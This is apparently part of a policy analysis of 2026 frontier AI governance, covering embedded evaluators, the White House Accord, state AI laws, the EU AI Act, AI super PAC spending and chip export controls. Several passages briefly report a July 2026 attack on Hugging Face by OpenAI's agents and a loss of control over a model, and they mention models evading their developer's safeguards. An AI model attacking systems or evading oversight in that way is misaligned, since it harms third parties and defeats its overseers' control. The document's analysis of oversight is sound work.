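On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access to a finished model is not enough. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught it. Other risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every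 place where it uses a model. Apollo had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack supports it.

The two companies have carried out their promises differently. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table, based on UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), gives the terms for some of the evaluators.

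| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic cannot block a report but may ask to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews of biological risks | SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
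| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised, because the evaluators see selected material instead of having an employee's general access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

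No federal law requires either company to give evaluators access, so each can decline to renew an agreement or offer worse terms next time. An evaluator's main defence is publicity. METR is allowed to say that Anthropic removed something and whether METR thought the removal was justified, and customers and legislators would notice if METR lost access. In Fearon's terms, this publicity could serve as a signal that everyone sees at once. But somebody would still have to act on the signal, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may hesitate to send it.

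Financial ties between evaluators and developers create a similar problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Before engaging Goodfire, OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down.

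METR has a better claim to independence. It had already published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, that must have been uncomfortable for OpenAI. The new arrangements are too recent to have been tested in a similar way. Apollo's four months should end around March 2027, and its two reports will show how much OpenAI asked it to remove.

### The White House Accord

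On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check both, and have an independent board committee review the results and make sure managers fix any problems.

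The Accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory could withdraw without breaking any law. If it falsely claimed to have an auditor, the FTC could act against it for deceiving consumers. Anthropic, as a listed company, could also face shareholder lawsuits over false statements. Under these laws, a company could still drop its safeguards as long as it was truthful about doing so.

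In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 of these companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. The average score was about half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%, which may partly reflect security measures that companies did not disclose. The wide gap between companies still suggests that voluntary commitments are unreliable when nobody checks them.

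The government did follow up this time. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and companies met on 3 December and set deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then too. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators at work, so they should easily meet the December deadline.

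Deadlines make a broken promise easier to see, but the companies still choose their auditors, and the Accord sets no penalty for a late or superficial audit. The White House could embarrass a company that missed a deadline, but it has little reason to while Trump is promoting the industry and praising its "self-policing". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes proposals in Congress that would require continuous independent evaluation. However, the lawyer Jonathan Tam noted that none of the federal proposals for mandatory audits had become law by late November.

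## Legislation and the industry's political spending

A company can leave the White House Accord after signing it, but only a legislature or a court can release it from a statute. By late November 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois had. The European Union's AI Act had applied to general-purpose models for more than a year. California weakened its bill before it became law, and New York weakened its Act after the governor signed it. Some of the changes matched what companies had asked for.

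### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write a safety plan and make sure they could shut the model down before they began training it. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

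OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments in July 2024, and legislators made several of them the next month. They dropped a proposed new agency, for example, and largely stopped the attorney general from suing before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. These amendments are good evidence of influence, because they followed a regulated company's request and reduced its obligations.

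California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, but the state's Chamber of Commerce and other groups urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. He did so on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill would give people false confidence because it covered only large, expensive models and left out smaller, specialised ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The chamber thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Newsom's objection was probably not the deciding reason for the veto, because the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models.

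Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the fight over SB 1047 was partly responsible for a shift in state bills from liability towards transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirements for audits, shutdown and safety measures before training.

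Legislators weakened SB 53 shortly before they passed it. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A fuller list from the California Legislature shows that amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the power of cities and counties to regulate frontier models. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use only internally, although they still had to send the state a confidential summary. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

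The change to incident reporting could matter a great deal. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone is injured or there is major property damage. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not meet that test. It might still count under another heading, for models that deliberately evade their developer's safeguards, but a company would have some room to argue that it did not.

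SB 53 also lets each company decide much of what it must do. A developer has to follow its published framework, but it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law did not require the company to keep it.

Supporters of this approach think that legislators do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and officials check the claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three state laws, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than legislators can update detailed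 rules. This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but the approach works only if somebody uses the evidence. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that California still has to get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

People who know how to oversee AI companies often move between government and the industry. One author of *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. Such moves give the regulator expertise it badly needs, but also mean that the people checking a company may have friends or future employers there.

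### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass a second one with the negotiated changes, according to KPMG.

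The second bill repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, according to its text on the New York State Senate website. The new article dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and its maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million, according to BillTrack50. The changes brought the law much closer to California's, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. It also added an oversight office that large developers must pay for, so the office may be able to grow without competing with schools and roads for money.

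Illinois went further than either. Its SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, which SB 1047 had required and SB 53 had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, as Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported. The House approved it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

Some of the industry opposed the audits. A lobby for start-ups called them an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers, although the duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, made a better objection in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. Any vague standard is difficult to enforce for this reason, and the problem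 is worse here because each auditor would be checking a framework that the company had written.

The audits will not begin until 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Auditors and officials need time to prepare, but the delay also gives companies almost 18 months to seek changes.

| Law | What its designers removed or weakened | What remains | When it applies |
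|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Proposed agency and most lawsuits before harm, then the whole bill | Nothing | Never; Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Audits, shutdown and pre-training duties from SB 1047; nine-tenths of its own maximum penalty | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection for employees | Since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models; nine-tenths of the maximum penalties | Published frameworks, faster incident reports, an office that developers pay for | From 1 January 2027 |
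| SB 315, Illinois | Most duties wait until 2028 | Published frameworks, faster incident reports, yearly independent audits | Ban on false statements from 1 January 2027, most other duties a year later |

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets employees sue over retaliation. This leaves enforcement to three elected officials who have many other cases to bring.

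### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

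An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one does not seem to have deterred the states much. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposed to state regulation of frontier AI, yet notes that more states have been considering similar bills. The American federal system gives outside designers some protection, because a company that wins over the president still has to defeat or persuade each state separately unless Congress preempts state law.

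Large developers can accept a few state laws if the laws are nearly identical. Legislators in the three states estimate that their states account for about 40% of the American AI market, so no major developer could easily stop selling there. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard and called the approach "reverse federalism". Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that the company published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315.

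The state laws also let a developer meet some of its duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). OpenAI had asked Newsom for something similar in August 2025, when it wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments. Accepting federal standards saves companies from doing the same work twice, but it could weaken the state laws if federal officials set a lenient standard and a state accepted it as equivalent.

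By late 2026 the argument over pre-emption had moved in the states' favour. A new draft of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier models, would override only state laws that are less strict, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers more models than the American state laws and gives its enforcer stronger powers. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how their models work, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk. Its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents.

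Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

For the first year, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not punish breaches of these duties. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, test models, fine developers, order them to fix problems, and restrict or withdraw models from the European market. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

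The Commission is unlikely to use its new powers quickly. It opened an investigation of Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017, and won the final appeal in 2024. A frontier model may be on the market for less than a year, so a fine that took seven years would come after the developer had replaced the model many times.

The EU has already delayed another part of the Act, the stricter duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect six days before the original deadline.

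By Olson's theory, a handful of frontier developers should find it easier to organise against a rule than the thousands of businesses that make or use high-risk systems. Yet the rules for high-risk systems were delayed and those for frontier developers were not. This may be because many of those businesses are European and their governments listen to them, while most frontier developers are American. The delay may also have had a cause other than lobbying, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

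### How much a fine would deter

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is more. At constant sales, 3% of turnover equals 11 days of revenue, but a fast-growing company can earn that amount in far fewer days by the time it pays the fine. The table applies the 3% to revenue figures disclosed by Anthropic and leaked from OpenAI, and assumes a decision in late 2026.

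| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Largest fine | $138 million | $392 million |
| Revenue per day, third quarter of 2026 | About $185 million | About $109 million |
| The fine as a share of current revenue | 18 hours | 3.6 days |

If the Commission waited until 2027, it could base the fine on turnover from 2026, which for Anthropic should be at least $50 billion. The maximum fine would then be about $1.5 billion, or eight days of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Slow enforcement therefore raises the maximum for a growing company, though it also gives the company longer to profit from the breach. For a conglomerate, the fine could be far larger relative to its AI business. Google's parent company had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and 3% of that would be $12 billion.

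A developer deciding whether to finish a required test would compare the fine with the cost of releasing its model late. Suppose a new model would raise daily revenue by a tenth, and half of the increase would be profit. Each day of delay would then cost Anthropic about $9 million and OpenAI about $5 million. If the fine were certain, a delay would cost Anthropic more than the fine after 15 days, and OpenAI after 72 days. With an even chance of being fined, those limits would fall to about 7 and 36 days. The fine alone might therefore not persuade Anthropic to finish safety tests that take a few weeks.

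Withdrawing a model from the market is a much greater threat than a fine. If Europe supplied a fifth of revenue, which is an invented figure, Anthropic would lose about $37 million in sales each day it could not sell there. Its losses would exceed the maximum fine after four days and reach about $13 billion after a year. For OpenAI, losses would exceed the maximum fine after 18 days. But European customers would lose the service too, so a developer may doubt that the Commission would keep a model off the market for long. The Commission could make the threat more believable by withdrawing only the newest model and leaving older ones on sale.

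The American state laws carry no such threat. California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, or 13 minutes of OpenAI's. Prosecutors can seek it for each violation, but a company would need well over a hundred violations to owe as much as the largest European fine. Unlike that fine, the penalty does not increase as a company grows. Developers that obey these laws probably do so because compliance is cheap and a public finding against them would be embarrassing.

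### Money in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. The table combines counts from a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit with donor details from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

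| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

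Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He came second. The result doesn't clearly show that money defeated a supporter of regulation, because his side had almost twice as much of it and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future did not get an opponent of AI regulation elected, but it may have taught other legislators that writing an AI law is dangerous for their careers.

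The network also lost support because of the victory. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would give no more. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. These setbacks suggest that the network's spending was limited more by how people reacted to it than by how much its donors could afford.

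Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the most it spent on any competitive race. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost in November in a state that usually votes Republican by a wide margin.

Wiener, who wrote California's two bills, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado both won with help from Public First. They are two of the country's best-known writers of state AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate.

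Many voters were worried about AI. NDTV Profit cites an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The second question combined AI with data centres, and voters who also approved dozens of local measures against data centres may have been thinking mainly of electricity bills. The polls also cannot show how many seats AI decided, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway.

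### Why raw win rates mislead

Of the candidates Leading the Future supported, 85% were elected, against 59% for Public First. This gap is weak evidence that Leading the Future was more successful, because a group can achieve almost any win rate it wants by supporting people who are going to win anyway. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI.

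*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much backing favourites can inflate a super PAC's win rate, using figures for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Fairshake claimed 86 victories in 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, one more than would be expected by chance. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

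Counting dollars is better than counting seats because it gives more weight to the races the donors cared about most. White's tracker, *Election results*, did this for crypto and AI money combined in the primaries for 88 seats. The donors got the result they wanted in 80 seats (91%), but 28% of the dollars were spent on the losing side.

The AI groups avoided most of the races that would have tested them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. A fair test would compare each candidate's share of the vote with a forecast made before the groups spent anything. It would also allow for the national swing to the Democrats, which helped Public First's Democratic candidates and hurt Leading the Future's Republicans whatever the groups did.

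Spending on candidates who are sure to win may make them more receptive to the donors later, but the early signs are mixed. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates it supported most heavily, wants federal "guardrails". But Jimmy Panetta of California, whom it also supported, has stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is close to the network's position.

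The new Congress will be a better test of that influence than the election was, because the network mainly needs to prevent laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats must find four Republicans even if they all agree. If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. An industry that has lost the public argument could therefore still block a strong federal law with a small number of allies. But if no law passes, it will be hard to tell whether the industry's money made the difference or Trump would have vetoed the law without any lobbying.

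The small amount of AI money involved limits what anyone can conclude from the election. Leading the Future's $54 million is about half a day of OpenAI's revenue, and far less than the $445 million that Elon Musk alone put into the campaign. This fits Tullock's puzzle, that companies spend surprisingly little on politics. The results are evidence that a modest amount of AI money could not overcome a hostile public. Ten times as much might have done better, although it might also have deepened voters' existing resentment of the money.

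### AI money on both sides

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, members of the elite all want the same thing, but the AI industry was divided in 2026. Going by Bloomberg's figures, the side that wanted stricter rules seems to have spent more, and it had significant backing from a frontier developer. Even OpenAI was split, since the company supported the Illinois law while its president funded a network that wants to override such laws.

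Anthropic may sincerely want regulation, or it may expect rules to burden its rivals more than itself, as Stigler's theory would predict. Its motive matters less to whether a rule survives than how far advocates of regulation come to depend on its money. Amodei gave Public First's network $1 million, and Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. If the network depends on that support, it may be reluctant to campaign for a law that Anthropic opposes, though this can't be known until such a law comes up.

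The split among companies still helps outsiders who design constraints. In the hypothetical example of a company contesting its regulator, all the money was on one side and could offset the regulator's formal advantage. When companies spend against each other, much of their money cancels out, and voters or officials may decide the result. Outsiders would lose this protection if the companies agreed, for instance on a weak federal law that overrode every state's laws.

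### Whether the laws needed the companies' consent

The American record so far fits the claim that frontier AI laws pass only when leading developers accept them. Most of them opposed California's SB 1047, and it failed. SB 53 required much less, won Anthropic's endorsement and passed. New York's legislature approved a strict bill, but the governor then had it rewritten to resemble SB 53, which companies were already following. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, and hardly anyone voted against it.

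There are only four cases, though, and they influenced one another. Legislators may have weakened the later bills because they had come to think disclosure was better policy, and companies may have accepted those bills because they were weak. Events also changed people's minds. In May 2026, a policy director at the nonprofit Secure AI told Illinois senators that three leading developers had reported that their own models might give meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Such reports would have made it harder for politicians to vote against a safety bill, whatever the companies wanted.

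New York's experience suggests that the companies' consent matters most when a bill reaches the governor. Both chambers passed the strict version of the RAISE Act despite industry opposition, just as California's had passed SB 1047, but in each state the governor gave way. A governor has to think about the whole state's economy and may hope for national office, and one person is easier to pressure than a majority of legislators. This is more a weakness in the design of American lawmaking than a sign that developers control it.

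Illinois is the best evidence that laws the industry accepts can still grow stricter. Its legislators added the yearly audits that California had dropped, over the objections of two industry groups, and the leading developers still supported the bill. The developers may no longer have minded audits, since both would soon have outside evaluators in their offices. They may instead have accepted audits to get a common standard, or to avoid what an angrier legislature might demand later. If either of the last two explanations is right, the companies' consent depends partly on what they expect to happen if they refuse, and voters in November made refusal look riskier.

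If a law took effect with its main duties intact despite open opposition from most frontier developers, that would be strong evidence that constraints do not need developers' consent. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it binds Meta even though Meta refused to sign the code of practice. But most other developers did sign, and the Commission has not yet shown whether it can make a reluctant developer comply.

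## Chips, electricity and government contracts as means of enforcement

A government can cut off something a developer needs instead of imposing a fine. A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers or authorities control. The American government decides who may export the most advanced AI chips, grid operators decide which data centres to connect, and a defence ministry can stop buying from a supplier. American authorities used all of these powers in 2026, and in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

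### When withholding an input works

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) argued that a country gains power over a trading partner when it can stop trade that the partner would find hard to replace. The threat is strongest when the country making the threat needs the trade much less than its partner does. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) added that a state can exploit a central point in a global network only if it has legal authority over the companies there and institutions able to use that authority.

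Timing matters as well. Let L be what a developer loses each month without the input, R the number of months its reserves last, S the months it needs to find a substitute, and D the months the controller can bear its own losses from withholding the input. If the reserves run out first, the developer loses:

L × (min(S, D) − R)

Suppose a developer would gain $400 million by breaking a rule. If the controller then withheld new chips, the developer would lose $50 million a month once its two months of reserves ran out. The developer needs a year to find another supplier, and the controller can hold out for nine months. The developer would lose $350 million, so it would break the rule. If the controller could hold out for 11 months, the loss would be $450 million and the developer would comply. But if the developer could find another supplier in eight months, it would lose at most $300 million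 however long the controller could hold out, so it would break the rule.

| What an outsider withholds | How soon it hurts | What the developer could use instead | Cost to the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Slowly, because installed chips keep working for years | Smuggled chips, rented capacity abroad, chips from other makers | Lost sales, retaliation, stronger foreign chip makers |
| Grid connections for new data centres | When planned capacity fails to open | Other sites, its own gas turbines | Lost investment and tax revenue |
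| Government contracts | At once, but only for that part of its revenue | Private customers | Replacing the service |
| Permission to offer a model | Within hours | Older models | Customers lose the service |

### American restrictions on chip sales to China

Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. These companies rely on American technology. The US government claims legal authority over many foreign products made with that technology, so it can block some sales from one foreign country to another.

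The resulting restrictions limit how much computing power Chinese developers can get and do not require them to test their models or make them safer. They are evidence of how strong a chokepoint is, but they do not show whether a government could use one to enforce a standard of conduct.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department required licences for chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links between chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
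| October 2023 | New limits covered those chips too | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 for China |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration limited chip exports to most of the world | The Trump administration repealed the rule in May, before most of it took effect |
| April 2025 | The government required a licence for the H20 | It allowed sales again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue |
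| December 2025 | Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, with the government taking 25% | The Commerce Department began approving Chinese buyers |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department acted against the rental of restricted chips abroad | Members of Congress sought stricter rules in the yearly defence bill |

The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, by the measure the rules use. Within three years, the government had gone from banning chips with deliberately slowed links to allowing one much more powerful than the H20, which it had briefly blocked that spring.

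The export restrictions did hinder Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet DeepSeek trained its V3 model that year on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Gaps in an early rule can matter long after a later rule closes them, because buyers keep the chips they already own.

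Chinese developers also found substitutes. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Some developers rented chips in Malaysia or Singapore, which for years was usually legal. Huawei's chips improved, although it could not make enough of them to replace Nvidia's.

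China could also put pressure on the United States. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in cars and weapons. In 2025 it restricted their export. That autumn, Washington suspended for a year a new rule extending US export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its newest controls in return. A government that restricts supplies to an opponent has to consider which supplies the opponent can restrict.

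### How Nvidia helped to loosen the restrictions

Nvidia cannot legally ship a restricted chip without a licence, so the American government formally controls these shipments. But Nvidia loses sales whenever the government refuses a licence, so it has reason to spend heavily on influencing the government's decisions. Lau and colleagues report that the December 2025 decision came after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump.

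Licensing records that a House committee released in November 2026 show that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. According to a *New York Times* investigation that Lau and colleagues cite, the approved companies also included some with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

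Nvidia's influence is probably only part of the explanation. Trump was negotiating a wider trade agreement with China and wanted the government to get a share of the revenue. Nvidia also made a serious argument that Chinese developers who depend on American chips are less likely to build an industry around Huawei's. Hirschman's reasoning supports part of this argument, because a country cannot threaten to stop sales it has already stopped. But selling chips creates leverage only if the seller is willing to stop later, and the customer can prepare in the meantime. China was supporting its own chip makers whether or not Nvidia could sell there.

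None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it later halted H200 shipments to China. Beijing had been discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips since 2025, so it also had some control over the trade. Up to that point, the licences were better evidence of Nvidia's influence in Washington than of a large increase in China's computing power.

The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, raises a similar issue. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether it had smuggled chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a report that the investigation continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, after which the department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. The transfer could mean Nvidia got an inconvenient investigation moved, or that the agents had found enough for prosecutors to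 take over. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies only on 23 November 2026, when both parties in Congress were criticising the department's record.

A week earlier, the department had issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. The latest version of a bill in Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would go further and permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. A ban set by statute would be harder for Nvidia to get lifted, because the company would have to persuade Congress and not just a president. In early December lawmakers were still negotiating.

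Nvidia responded by looking for Democratic lobbyists and announcing that some foreign cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were. The verification requirement may be useful, but it also gives legislators a reason to think a stricter law is unnecessary. This is close to what Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts.

### Who decided who would run Nvidia

Nvidia's board and the president had a direct test of power the same month. Huang resigned on 12 November, while the board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. On 17 November the board's chairman said it did not intend to bring him back, but it did so six days later.

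Trump had no formal role in the decision. According to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled*, he publicly urged the board to rehire Huang and afterwards said the board had decided "to do what we wanted them to do". CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that administration officials offered the company assurances after a weekend of planning. In a statement printed in Mint's *Nvidia Board decided to reinstate Jensen Huang on Sunday*, Nvidia said information from senior officials had convinced the board that Huang posed no national security risk.

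Trump wanted Nvidia to reverse a decision about its own leadership, and within days it did. This could be read as proof that the state is stronger than even the most valuable supplier of AI chips. But Trump used that strength to restore Huang, who had lobbied his administration to loosen its export restrictions. Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and Trump regards the AI industry as an engine of the stock market, as AP notes. His intervention may therefore also be an example of structural power.

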